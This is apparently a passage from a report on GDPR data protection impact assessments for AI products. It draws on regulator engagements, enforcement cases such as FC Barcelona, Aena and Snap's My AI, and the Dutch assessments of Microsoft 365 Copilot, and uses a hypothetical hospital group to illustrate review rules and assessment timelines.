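Bard launched in the EU on 13 July 2023, about a month later. Google had given users more information and control over their data, and it agreed to send the DPC a report after three months. The DPC used its right to demand information but did not announce a formal ban. Google chose to wait, but it is hard to call that choice entirely free, because launching without answering the DPC would have risked an order. Much of the delay seems to have been avoidable, since Google could have sent its DPIA weeks before the planned launch date.

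The Data Protection Commission's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) dates its strategy of engaging with companies on AI to the same year.

### Meta's AI training and assistant in 2024 and 2025

Meta planned to start training its language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU on 26 June 2024. Earlier that month the campaign group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. On 14 June Meta announced that it would pause the plan.

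The DPC and Meta agree that the DPC asked for a delay and that Meta accepted. The DPC's annual report calls this Meta's "decision to pause". Meta said that it was disappointed, that it had kept the European authorities informed since March, and that it had already acted on their comments.

Meta also held back its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe, arguing that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. The DPC's request concerned the training, so withholding the assistant was Meta's own decision. The assistant's later release supports that reading, because Meta began it on 20 March 2025, before resuming the training, and said it had not trained the model on EU users' data. Meta blamed Europe's complex regulation for the wait.

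In the meantime, the DPC had asked the EDPB for a common position on AI models, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. Meta sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025 and started training on 27 May, 11 months after the original date. By then it had:

- sent users clearer notices, with a longer period before training began;
- made the objection form easier to use and ensured that it worked inside the apps and across Europe;
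- told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private;
- improved its measures to remove identifying details and filter both the training data and the model's output.

The DPC also required a report on whether the safeguards work. It stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant with the GDPR.

The pause was shorter in the UK, where the ICO had also asked Meta to wait. Meta said in September 2024 that it would resume there after changing its notices and objection form. The ICO, too, said it had not approved the plan. The DPC had to coordinate with the other European authorities, and the wait for the EDPB's opinion probably explains part of the difference.

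### Products that launched after talks

Other companies contacted the DPC several months before launch. The dates come from the DPC's annual report:

| Product | Talks began | EU launch | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's face recognition against fake celebrity adverts | September 2024 | March 2025 | Clearer notices about the photos and how long Meta keeps data |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Specific notices, with advice to watch what the agent does |
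| Etsy's customer service chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | A link to more information in the first message, and stated retention periods |
| LinkedIn's AI training | March 2025 | Planned for November 2025 | Less data, better notices, and stronger protection for under-18s and sensitive content |

The gap is five to eight months in each case, but it doesn't measure delay, because the companies were still developing or preparing their products during that time. LinkedIn had chosen November before the talks began. The DPC does not give the launch dates the other companies originally wanted.

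The talks about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table, show how detailed this work can be. The DPC read OpenAI's DPIA, then asked for a demonstration of how the system works internally so that it could see the promised safeguards. A hospital could ask its own vendor for the same kind of demonstration.

Talks with the regulator sometimes lead companies to drop part of a plan. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train AI on people's private messages. The companies would have obtained the messages through AI agents or similar tools connected to services such as email. The DPC objected that people writing to an agent's user would probably not know that the agent existed.

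The DPC told the companies that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that it would act if necessary. The companies gave commitments, and the DPC did not issue an order. Several also promised not to train on special category data, and talks on that point continue.

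## Review after launch and penalties for missing or weak assessments

Once management has approved the DPIA and doctors are using the tool, the hospital group must keep the assessment accurate. Article 35(11) requires a controller to check, where necessary, that it is processing the data as the DPIA describes. As Rijo notes, it must do this at least when the risk changes. The GDPR sets no fixed interval for reviews.

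The ICO calls the DPIA a "live" document and expects a reassessment if the nature, scope, context or purpose of the processing changes. AI tools change in these ways often:

- The vendor replaces the model. The new version can make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer overall.
- Someone switches on a new feature. An update might add suggested diagnoses and turn them on by default.
- Staff find a new use. A manager might start reading the usage logs to see which doctors work slowest.
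- The patients change, for example because the group opens a clinic in another district.

A vendor that hosts the tool can make the first two changes overnight, without anyone at the hospital installing anything.

### A note, a partial revision or a new DPIA

The GDPR does not say how much work each kind of change requires, so the group needs a rule of its own. A workable one has three levels:

| Response | When it is enough | What the group does |
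|---|---|---|
| Note | Every fact, safeguard and score in the DPIA is still correct | Records the change, the date, what it checked and who checked it |
| Partial revision | The purpose is the same, but the data, people, recipients, safeguards or error rates have changed | Rewrites the affected parts and anything that depends on them, then asks for the DPO's advice and a new approval |
| New DPIA | The tool has a new purpose, or begins to influence decisions about people that it did not influence before | Screens the new use and, if it is high-risk, assesses it from the beginning |

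The purpose separates the second level from the third because the group tested necessity and proportionality against it, and those tests no longer apply if the purpose changes. The group should use the rule before a change goes live and choose the higher level when in doubt. A revision that leaves a high residual risk also requires prior consultation.

Suppose the vendor announces a new language model. The group kept its 200 simulated consultations, which contain no patient data, so it can replay them through the new version and have doctors check the drafts. Five signed notes (2.5%) contain a serious error, compared with four before, so the likelihood stays at level 2 on the group's scale. The separate test with second-language speakers also stays within its limit, and the vendor confirms that the servers, subprocessors and retention periods are the same, so a note about the change is enough.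 If eight signed notes (4%) had contained a serious error, the likelihood would have risen to level 3 and the score to 12, over the limit of 10. The group would then have had to find another safeguard and revise the DPIA, or stay on the old version.

Next, the group wants to use the tool in its children's clinics, which it left out of the original scope. The purpose is still to save doctors time, so a partial but large revision of the assessment is enough. The group has to test how well the speech model recognizes young children's speech. It must also decide who can refuse the recording, and what happens if a parent agrees and a teenager objects. It should repeat the proportionality test, since leaked details could affect a child for decades. The data-flow diagram and the assessment of transfers to the United States may need no changes.

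The vendor then offers to rank patients by how urgently they need a follow-up appointment. The tool would help decide who sees a doctor first, so the group needs the new DPIA and the AI Act check that it planned for in its scope statement. The group's evidence about errors in notes would reveal little about errors in the ranking, and a doctor who checks one patient's note cannot see that another patient has dropped down the list. The group can still reuse its description of the recordings and servers.

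### Changes that nobody announces

Some risks grow without any decision by the hospital or the vendor. For example, the tool makes serious errors in 15% of drafts for second-language speakers and 5% of drafts for fluent speakers. If the share of patients who are second-language speakers grew from a fifth to two-fifths, the overall rate of drafts with serious errors would rise from 7% to 9% without any change to the model.

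The ICO also warns that people may change their behaviour in response to the processing, which it calls concept drift. For instance, doctors might start summarising aloud for the microphone, and patients might take the summary as the end of the appointment and not ask a question they still had.

The group therefore needs regular checks as well as a rule for announced changes. The CNIL wants controllers to put their safeguards into an action plan and monitor them. The hospital group could have doctors compare a random sample of signed notes with the transcripts every month, before the vendor deletes the transcripts. The sample has to be fairly large to show a change in the error rate. If 2% of notes are seriously wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one such note on average, so a doubling of the rate would be hard to notice. A sample of 400 would contain about eight, and an increase to 16 would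 stand out. Checking 400 notes at three minutes each would take 20 hours. The DPIA has to cover this check too, because doctors would be reading the transcripts of colleagues' patients.

### Organisations without an assessment

Regulators can ask for the DPIA at any time, and several have penalised organisations whose assessment was missing or weak. Spain's authority, the AEPD, has been especially active on biometric systems, which identify people or check their identity from features such as the face or voice.

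The AEPD fined LaLiga, the Spanish football league, €1 million for introducing biometric access controls at stadiums without first carrying out a DPIA, according to the entry *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics* reports that the system dated from the 2015/2016 season, before the GDPR applied, and that the AEPD had warned the league the year before the fine. LaLiga challenged the fine in court.

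Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry into a similar question on 12 September 2024, namely whether Google had met any duty to carry out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, the language model that ran Bard for part of 2023. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, so it has established no breach and imposed no sanction. A decision could clarify what developers must assess before training, which would help customers such as the hospital group judge a vendor's evidence.

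### FC Barcelona's member census

FC Barcelona wrote an assessment that rated 14 of 17 risks low and the other three negligible, but the AEPD still fined the club €500,000 for breaching Article 35. *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*, an analysis on the Spanish sports law site IUSPORT, dates the decision to 18 December 2025. The AEPD published it on 4 March 2026.

FC Barcelona's board agreed in June 2022 to update the register of members, and the online process opened in March 2023. According to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*, members scanned an identity document and took a selfie while moving their head as instructed. Software then compared measurements of the two faces. Members could also record their voice to create a voice profile. One member complained in April that members could not finish the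 online process without giving facial data, and the club suspended the biometric checks.

The AEPD found faults in several parts of the assessment:

- **Description.** The club listed names, identity numbers and an "image (photograph)" among the data, but did not clearly identify the facial biometric data.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** It treated face comparison as already settled, and did not properly examine alternatives such as checking members' identity in person, which it offered at its offices.
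- **Risks.** It gave low ratings that did not reflect how sensitive biometric data is.

These faults are connected. A club that records a face scan as a photograph will probably underestimate the harm from a leak, because members can replace a photograph but not their face. The seventeen ratings depended on the description, so completing them could not correct a mistake in it.

The club argued that the AEPD's guidance at the time placed biometric data used to confirm someone's identity outside Article 9. The AEPD closed the Article 9 part of the case but replied that the duty to carry out a DPIA did not depend on that question. A hospital with a good argument about its legal basis could likewise breach Article 35. The fine was 5% of the €10 million maximum that the AEPD used as its reference.

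### Facial recognition at Spanish airports

On 6 November 2025, the AEPD imposed a much larger fine, €10,043,002, on Aena, an airport operator that had tested facial recognition for passengers at several airports.

Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2962* describes a failure by Aena to carry out a DPIA before the pilot, whereas the law firm CMS says Aena provided one that did not show the processing to be necessary and proportionate. Both could be right, because the AEPD made clear in the FC Barcelona case that it does not accept a document as a DPIA just because it has the expected headings.

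CMS also reports that the AEPD suspended all of Aena's biometric processing until the company had a valid DPIA. Such a suspension could cost more than the fine if an organisation has built its work around the system.

Aena called the fine disproportionate and said it would challenge it in court, according to Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain’s data watchdog* (2025). It also stressed that no data had leaked. That might justify a lower fine, but it doesn't answer the main charge, which is about what Aena had assessed before it began scanning passengers' faces.

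In an earlier, smaller case of the same weakness, the AEPD fined GSMA, the organiser of the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona, €200,000 under Article 35 on 24 February 2023. TechPlugged's *GSMA fined for failing to carry out DPIA on biometric data collection* reports that GSMA's assessment of an automated identity check at the entrance was superficial and did not properly address the risks or whether the check was necessary. A later AEPD document shows that GSMA asked the agency to reconsider the fine.

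### People missing from the risk assessment

A controller may assess the risks to its customers carefully but overlook those to its own staff. *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*, a note by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth on the 2021 decision, says the AEPD found Mercadona's DPIA for facial recognition in its shops incomplete because it left out the risks to employees, whom the cameras also recorded.

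The AEPD set the fine at €3.15 million and reduced it by a fifth because Mercadona paid voluntarily. The fine also covered more basic breaches, including the use of biometric data without a valid exception under Article 9, so we can't tell from the total how much the defective DPIA cost the company. The hospital group could easily repeat the omission, because the tool records doctors all day but each patient for only a few minutes.

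### Snap's My AI

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a DPIA for generative AI. It concerns My AI, a chatbot that Snap built on OpenAI's technology and added to Snapchat. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April.

Snap completed its first DPIA three days before the launch and had written four versions by 26 May. When the ICO asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, saying it was still updating the "live document". The ICO then used its legal power to demand every version. In October 2023, the ICO provisionally concluded that none of the four met Article 35's requirements.

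Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept each kind of data. It had not considered whether people might tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. It had rated the likelihood and severity of each risk in single words, without giving reasons.

Its safeguards had similar gaps. In the first two versions, Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17 but listed no extra measures for them. It also claimed that its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking conversations, without describing those policies.

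Snap removed another safeguard after the launch. In the first three versions of the DPIA, it relied on a notice that told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. It later moved that instruction from the notice to a support page. Snap never explained this change in the DPIA, even though there was evidence that users were sharing special category data. Under the rule proposed for the hospital group, removing a safeguard would require at least a partial revision.

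All four versions also recorded a high residual risk for teenagers, which should have led Snap to consult the ICO before the launch. A senior executive said in a witness statement that Snap had actually judged the risk to be medium and had copied the mistake from one version to the next. The ICO accepted this, although it noted inconsistencies in Snap's account. Checking the final page before each approval could have prevented that part of the investigation.

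The ICO had proposed ordering Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate DPIA. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the first launch. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with Article 35 and that Snap had not breached the duty to consult. It imposed no sanction, so Snap had nothing to appeal. In its closing statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

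FC Barcelona was fined even though it stopped its biometric checks after the first complaint. Snap kept its chatbot running, fixed its DPIA and avoided a sanction. The two regulators apply almost the same legal text, but the ICO had proposed an order to correct the problem, and Snap had corrected it by the time the ICO made its decision. Controllers elsewhere cannot count on avoiding a sanction by fixing their DPIAs.

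### Recurring defects

The same few defects appear in cases about very different systems. The hospital group can look for each of them in its own DPIA:

| Defect | Case | What the hospital group can check |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | LaLiga | Every AI tool in use has a DPIA or a record of why it does not need one |
| An adequate version only after launch | Snap | Management approved the complete DPIA before the first real consultation |
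| An incomplete description of the data | FC Barcelona, Snap | The list includes voices, logs and remarks about relatives |
| A method chosen before the comparison | FC Barcelona | The group gave dictation a fair test and recorded the results |
| Missing people or risks | Mercadona, Snap | Doctors, companions and second-language speakers appear in the risk assessment |
| Safeguards without evidence | Snap | Each safeguard has a test, a date and a result |

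### How far the cases define an adequate DPIA

Most of these decisions explain why a DPIA failed. The fifth version of Snap's DPIA is more useful as a model because the ICO describes what made it adequate.

In that version, Snap traced the data separately for text messages and images. It listed what it sent to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the adverts. It gave the number of users and a retention period for each kind of data, such as 180 days for the technical details of each query. It described how employees get access to conversations, for how long, and who approves it. For each of seven risks, Snap explained the likelihood, the severity, the effect of its safeguards and the risk that remained. It also explained which other safeguards it had rejected and why. A separate section assessed the risks to teenagers and described measures to protect them, including a way for parents to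 see whether their child was using the chatbot.

The ICO did not endorse Snap's conclusions. For example, Snap concluded that people were likely to be "more tentative" with My AI than with older online services. The ICO accepted this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but did not decide whether the answer was reasonable. It also made no finding on Snap's legal bases or on whether its retention periods were lawful. A controller can therefore have an adequate DPIA for processing that breaks another part of the GDPR.

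A court may look more closely at the reasoning, and careful work may not be enough if the controller starts from a wrong legal conclusion. In a 2019 case about police facial recognition in Wales, the High Court said that a controller must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", a test that the ICO quotes in the Snap decision. The High Court accepted the police force's assessment, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found it deficient. The force had wrongly concluded that its use of the cameras respected people's right to privacy. Its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because the force had missed this, it had not properly assessed the risks.

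The cases are less helpful for judging borderline assessments. None shows how many simulated consultations a hospital should test, or what error rate is too high for a clinical note. Most concern biometrics, and most come from one country's regulator. The fines for breaches of Article 35 alone range from €200,000 to just over €10 million, so they are also a poor guide to what a hospital would be fined for a similar mistake.

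## How long assessments take

The GDPR sets no deadline for completing a DPIA, except that the controller must finish it before the processing starts. A hospital group could take three weeks or a year, as long as no doctor uses the AI system to record a real patient before the assessment is finished. The time limits for prior consultation apply only to how long the regulator has to respond.

### Working time and elapsed time

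Working time is the hours people spend on an assessment, and elapsed time is the calendar time from the request to the decision. If the DPO needs four hours to read the hospital group's draft but has no free afternoon for two weeks, the advice takes four hours of working time and two weeks of elapsed time. The group needs to know the working time to plan its budget and the elapsed time to plan its launch.

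The working time an assessment needs and the time that passes before it is finished can differ greatly, even for a small update. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), a blog post about a new supplier behind Microsoft's Copilot, estimates that updating an existing DPIA for the change takes half a day to a full day, but it gives no supporting data, so the estimate is weak evidence. The change took effect in January and the post dates from April, so a customer that had not started the update by then was three months late.

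The reported length of an assessment also depends on which start and end dates are used. Suppose the hospital's project manager submits a form on 1 March, the DPO's office returns it because the retention periods are missing, and the manager resubmits it on 1 April. The DPO advises on 15 April. Counting from the resubmission, the office could truthfully report that it took two weeks, although the department that wants the tool has waited more than six.

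Averages can also mislead because they usually cover only finished assessments. If eight out of ten assessments took six weeks each and the other two are still open after 30 weeks, the average for finished work is six weeks. Counting the open ones at 30 weeks raises it to almost 11. A service target, such as a promise of advice within ten working days, is an office's aim rather than a record of how long the work took, and it often covers only one step.

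### What published assessments reveal about time

Good data on duration are hard to find. Wairimu and colleagues say there is little robust evidence on the practical side of privacy assessments. Of the nine earlier interview-based studies they list, they find that only three began to take account of the GDPR's effects. One of these gathered its data four months before the GDPR applied, another dealt only with smart cities, and the third covered a single company. Their own research questions include how professionals divide the work, deal with vendors and revise assessments, but not how long any of this takes.

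Vendor surveys are a poor substitute for data on how long DPIAs take. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and so benefits from such worries. The figure also combines delays with cancellations, and it concerns security rather than the time a DPIA takes.

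The dates on published DPIAs are more reliable, although they usually cover only part of the process. NHS.net Connect, the shared email and collaboration service for health staff in England, has a *Data Protection Impact Assessment Copilot Chat* for Microsoft's AI chat tool. Reviewers first looked at a draft on 21 July 2025, and version 1.0 followed 10 to 15 weeks later, in October. This period excludes the time spent writing the first draft.

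This example is useful because it concerns data protection alone. A late AI project in a hospital may also be waiting for money, IT connections or clinical safety checks, so we cannot tell from its launch date how much of the delay was due to the DPIA. NHS England's warning about delays from hospitals' own versions of its technology assessment form has the same limitation, since the form covers much more than data protection.

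Two Danish government agencies revised their assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot 12 weeks after the first version. Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) lists the first version as dated 1 December 2025 and the second, with updated annexes and content, as dated 23 February 2026. These dates show how soon a finished DPIA can need revising, but not how long the first version took.

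An assessment's length gives a rough idea of the work involved. The Danish document has 245 pages. A small pilot can still have a long assessment. The ICO (2024) drafted a 169-page DPIA for its pilot of the same product, although the pilot was to have only about 30 users. It planned to revise the DPIA before any wider launch. Page counts cannot be converted into hours, though, because a team may copy many pages from a form or a supplier's manual and spend days on one paragraph about necessity.

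Finishing an assessment early may also achieve little if it is inadequate, as the ICO provisionally found Snap's first DPIA for My AI to be.

### The Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most steps in the Dutch public sector's assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot have public dates. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and the paid version can search an organisation's own files. Two bodies assessed it on behalf of many others: SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes, and SLM Rijk, an office in the Ministry of Justice and Security that manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

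*Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, Cursor, reports that the university and twenty other institutions were already trying the product in a pilot that began in May 2024 and was coordinated by SURF. Fifty Eindhoven employees took part.

SURF carried out its assessment with outside privacy experts during 2024. The first version, dated 17 December, ran to 213 pages and listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, the Dutch IT news site Computable reported. SURF advised institutions not to use the product, but said it would withdraw that advice if Microsoft dealt with the high risks.

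The next day, SLM Rijk told government bodies in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) that they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. It had contacted Microsoft repeatedly and suggested solutions, but wrote that it had received no concrete commitments. Talks were to start in January, and SLM Rijk would reassess Copilot once the two sides agreed on adequate measures.

Microsoft had in fact just made some promises. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces a letter to SLM Rijk, apparently from 16 December, that set 4 April 2025 as the target date. The promises differed a good deal in how concrete they were:

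| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft promised by 4 April 2025 | SURF's rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who asked for their data received incomplete and incomprehensible results | To explore a better format and provide a reading guide | Low |
| Microsoft did not explain which data it collected about the use of Copilot | To give more detail on the types of data, their purposes and typical retention periods | Low |
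| Copilot could produce false or incomplete statements about people | To discuss an industry standard and investigate ways for customers to assess accuracy | Medium |
| Microsoft could keep data about users for so long that someone might re-identify them | To keep personal data in diagnostic records for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes | Medium |

Only the last promise contained a number. Most of the others were promises to discuss or investigate something, which may explain why SLM Rijk did not count them as concrete.

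### What organisations could do while they waited

Despite a negative assessment, SLM Rijk allowed existing pilots to continue if they stayed manageable, for example if organisations avoided full deployment, supervised the pilots properly and excluded tasks aimed at processing personal data. It also told government bodies to improve their data governance, choose possible uses and write policies in the meantime.

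In January 2025 Eindhoven's privacy team was working out the conditions under which the Copilot pilot could continue, and the university was waiting for the outcome of SURF's talks. Until then it limited use to less than 1% of its employees.

The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the municipalities' joint information security service, gave them slightly different advice. Its *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025) applied the DPIA's "do not use" recommendations only to the processing of personal data, so a municipality could still have Copilot write a text about a local event. The service told municipalities never to use Copilot with special category data and to be extremely cautious with any other personal data.

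This narrower reading shortened the wait for harmless tasks, but an earlier agreement with Microsoft would not have made municipalities ready, because they also had to prepare their own files. Copilot draws on any files an organisation gives it access to, so sensitive documents need labels and proper access limits. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst said that setting this up takes a lot of time and that most municipalities had not done it.

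SLM Rijk also paused a second assessment, which covered Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights. The law did not require it, and SLM Rijk had begun it to gain experience with a Dutch method for assessing algorithms. The method turned out to be less suitable for a general-purpose AI system, so SLM Rijk put the work on hold to look for other methods and for guidance from regulators.

### From negotiation to revised advice

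In April 2025, Microsoft announced that it had met its commitments before the target date and was confident that SLM Rijk and SURF could reconsider the high ratings (Microsoft, 2025). SURF acknowledged improvements in June but remained cautious, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. SURF published the updated assessment, now 217 pages long, on 11 September.

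Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the update, lists two medium and nine low risks in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). SURF no longer advised against all use. Institutions could consider limited use if they first took many precautions, such as blocking access to the Bing search engine, writing clear policies and checking the quality of work produced with Copilot. Most of the low ratings depended on these precautions. Microsoft (2025) reported on 15 September that SLM Rijk now also advised responsible adoption.

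Different parties were waiting at different times:

| Period | Approximate length | Who was waiting, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 to 4 April 2025 | 15 weeks | SURF and SLM Rijk, for Microsoft's explanations and changes |
| 4 April to 11 September 2025 | 23 weeks | Microsoft, for the reassessment |
| 11 September 2025 to 27 May 2026 | 37 weeks | SURF, for further changes and information from Microsoft |

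Universities and government bodies were waiting for advice throughout the first two periods, which together lasted 38 weeks. Of those, 23 weeks came after Microsoft said it had finished. The dates do not show how much of that time was spent on testing and how much on further questions to Microsoft.

The testing was substantial. Privacy Company intercepted network traffic while using Copilot and found 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker. It also checked Copilot's answers, one of which named five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them.

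The product also changed during the assessment. Microsoft added a "Workplace Harms" filter before the four original problems were settled, and SURF then needed to know how the filter worked. PPC Land reports that Microsoft had published only four sentences about its purpose.

A negotiation may continue even after a vendor does what it promised. Microsoft offered in its first letter to limit retention to 18 months and adopted that limit, but SURF still considered it excessive. The two sides could have discovered this disagreement in December if SURF had said which period it would accept. The hospital group can avoid the same problem by giving its vendor a specific requirement, such as deleting transcripts after seven days, instead of asking for "shorter retention".

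### The latest position on Copilot

SURF planned another evaluation after six months and warned that it might raise the medium ratings to high if Microsoft did too little. Microsoft reported the next result after more than eight months. Kimmijser (2026) wrote in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* on 27 May that SURF and SLM Rijk had not changed their advice. Responsible use remained possible, and the two medium risks were still accuracy and the retention of diagnostic data.

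Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and the word "completed" in the title is optimistic because two of the original four risks remain open. But an independent report supports the main point. *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026), published in the University of Twente's newspaper on 10 September, reported that SURF continued to see some privacy risks. Twente still planned to start a pilot for 250 employees at the end of that month, and its head of information security cited the thorough data protection assessment as one reason for going ahead.

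Twente's pilot was due to start about a year after SURF withdrew its general objection, so the DPIA cannot explain the whole delay. The university wanted to fully secure its data first. It also knew that many employees were already using AI tools it did not provide, and preferred to offer them a supervised one.

The case is a poor guide to how long an ordinary DPIA takes, because SURF and SLM Rijk assessed a product with many uses and negotiated for whole sectors. Each institution also still had to assess its own use. But a single hospital would have had less influence over Microsoft and might have waited as long for the same changes, or never obtained them.

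### A calendar for the hospital group

The following illustrative calendar for the note-drafting tool compares doing every step in order with doing some at the same time. All the durations and hours are assumptions, not averages from real hospitals.

| Step | Elapsed time | Weeks if done in order | Weeks with overlap | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and screening | 1 week | 1 | 1 | 4 hours |
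| Scoping | 2 weeks | 2–3 | 2–3 | 16 hours |
| Vendor evidence | 6 weeks | 4–9 | 4–9 | 10 hours |
| Security review | 4 weeks | 10–13 | 10–13 | 40 hours |
| Risk assessment | 3 weeks | 14–16 | 11–13 | 30 hours |
| Consultation of patients and staff | 3 weeks | 17–19 | 7–9 | 20 hours |
| DPO's advice | 2 weeks | 20–21 | 14–15 | 8 hours |
| Approval | 1 week | 22 | 16 | 2 hours |

The assessment takes 22 weeks if the group completes the steps one after another. Consulting patients and staff while waiting for the vendor saves three weeks, and assessing risks during the security review saves another three, which brings the total to 16. Either way, the work takes 130 hours, or just over three weeks full-time for one person.

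Getting the vendor's evidence takes six weeks but only 10 hours of the DPIA team's work, mostly sending reminders and reading replies, so adding staff to the team would not shorten the wait. If the vendor needed 15 weeks, the time Microsoft was given to meet its first commitments, the plan would take 25 weeks instead of 16. If the vendor replied in three weeks, the plan would take 13.

Some steps could take longer without delaying the decision. The risk assessment could take four weeks instead of three, because the security review takes four anyway. Consultation could last seven weeks if it began in week 4, which would help if a works council needed several meetings. But each week cut from the DPO's advice would bring the decision forward by a week, because nothing else happens during that step.

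Because of the overlap, patients and staff would comment before the group had all the vendor's answers, and the group might have to consult them again if an important fact changed. The DPIA team would also start scoring risks before the security team had finished. It could begin with the severity of each harm, which depends less on the vendor's security, and settle the likelihoods in week 13. If the security team then found a fault that took the vendor three weeks to correct, the total would rise to 19 weeks.

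Prior consultation would add 8 to 14 weeks, bringing the total to 24 to 30 weeks with overlap or 30 to 36 weeks without it. These figures assume that the authority never suspends the deadline while waiting for information.

To get a decision by 1 September 2027, the group would have to start by 31 March if it did the steps in order, or by 12 May if it overlapped them. If it also had to allow for the longest prior consultation, it would have to start the overlapping plan by 3 February. It should also leave at least a week between the decision and the launch to sign the contract and do the final check of the live settings.

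## Why assessments stall for months

The best direct evidence on why assessments stall comes from an interview study by Wairimu and colleagues. In it, 26 privacy professionals interviewed between February and April 2025 described how organisations start, staff, check and update assessments. Their accounts help explain why assessments get stuck but don't show how many weeks each problem adds.

### What privacy professionals report

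The interviewees included DPOs, lawyers, consultants and engineers with 4 to 29 years' experience, and 19 of them worked in Europe. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers asked interviewees to check their transcripts. Few new themes came up after the nineteenth interview. However, the interviewees were describing their own work from memory.

Twelve interviewees treated the DPIA as a separate exercise, while nine built it into existing processes such as project or risk management. A separate DPIA can start late because no step in the project plan requires anyone to begin it. Several interviewees therefore recommended building it in. A Dutch adviser disagreed and warned that a DPIA inside a general business review can shrink to one or two performance indicators. The study does not compare how quickly the two groups worked.

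A survey from the same spring gives a rather different picture of the main difficulties. Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, analysed anonymous answers from 29 people who had worked on DPIAs, most of them in large organisations. The table compares the closest categories in the two studies:

| Difficulty | Interviews (26 people) | Survey (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
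| Organisation and culture | 23 (88%) | Not on the list of answers |
| Assessing and reducing risks | 13 (50%) | 5 (17%) for finding risks, 8 (28%) for finding safeguards |
| Time | 5 (19%) | 17 (59%) |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 5 (19%) | 7 (24%) |
| Complexity of the processing | 4 (15%) | 23 (79%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Survey respondents chose up to three difficulties from a list, whereas interviewees could raise as many as they liked in their own words. "Organisation and culture" is also a broad category that includes limited resources and managers who see no value in a DPIA, so some of the interviewees' complaints in this category may be about time.

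The two studies are not fully independent either. Both recruited people through privacy networks, and one of the survey's authors commented on the interview questions. Some people may have taken part in both.

### Delays in NHS hospitals

*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that planned to use the same AI tool to find spinal fractures in existing CT scans. Each hospital needed assurance from its information governance staff, who handle data protection, and received it between 5 and 13 months after signing the contract. Since the product was the same, differences between the hospitals probably explain most of that range. All five required a DPIA, but two also wanted a data protection agreement and two wanted the NHS's technology assessment form.

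Data protection caused only part of the delay. One hospital withdrew, and the other four waited another 7 to 12 months between the assurance and the first patient's scan. The reasons included a shortage of IT staff and the need to coordinate with other suppliers.

A larger evaluation, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that buying and introducing the tools took longer than expected in an NHS England programme for 66 hospital trusts. It lists differences in local governance among the difficulties, along with busy clinicians, varied IT systems and uneven data quality.

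Similar delays occur without AI. *A longitudinal qualitative evaluation of the rollout of a complex digital intervention* examined the introduction of SMASH, a dashboard that used patient data from family doctors in one English region. Interviewees said information governance caused the most significant delay. The project team had discussed this risk at meetings in 2018 and 2019, but it had no specialist and left the work to its clinical lead. Ten localities each had their own information governance lead, and hundreds of doctors had to approve the data-sharing agreements. These agreements are not DPIAs, but a DPIA that needs many approvals can stall in the same way.

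### Starting after the purchase

Five of the 26 interviewees said that organisations mostly treat the DPIA as an afterthought. In *Privy* (2025), a practitioner who tried a tool for finding privacy risks in AI products similarly admitted that "we didn't think about the privacy thing until the end".

Starting a DPIA late causes delay because a vendor that has already sold its product has less reason to change it. The vendor can refuse, charge for the work or put it off until the next release, and the DPIA has to wait for the answer.

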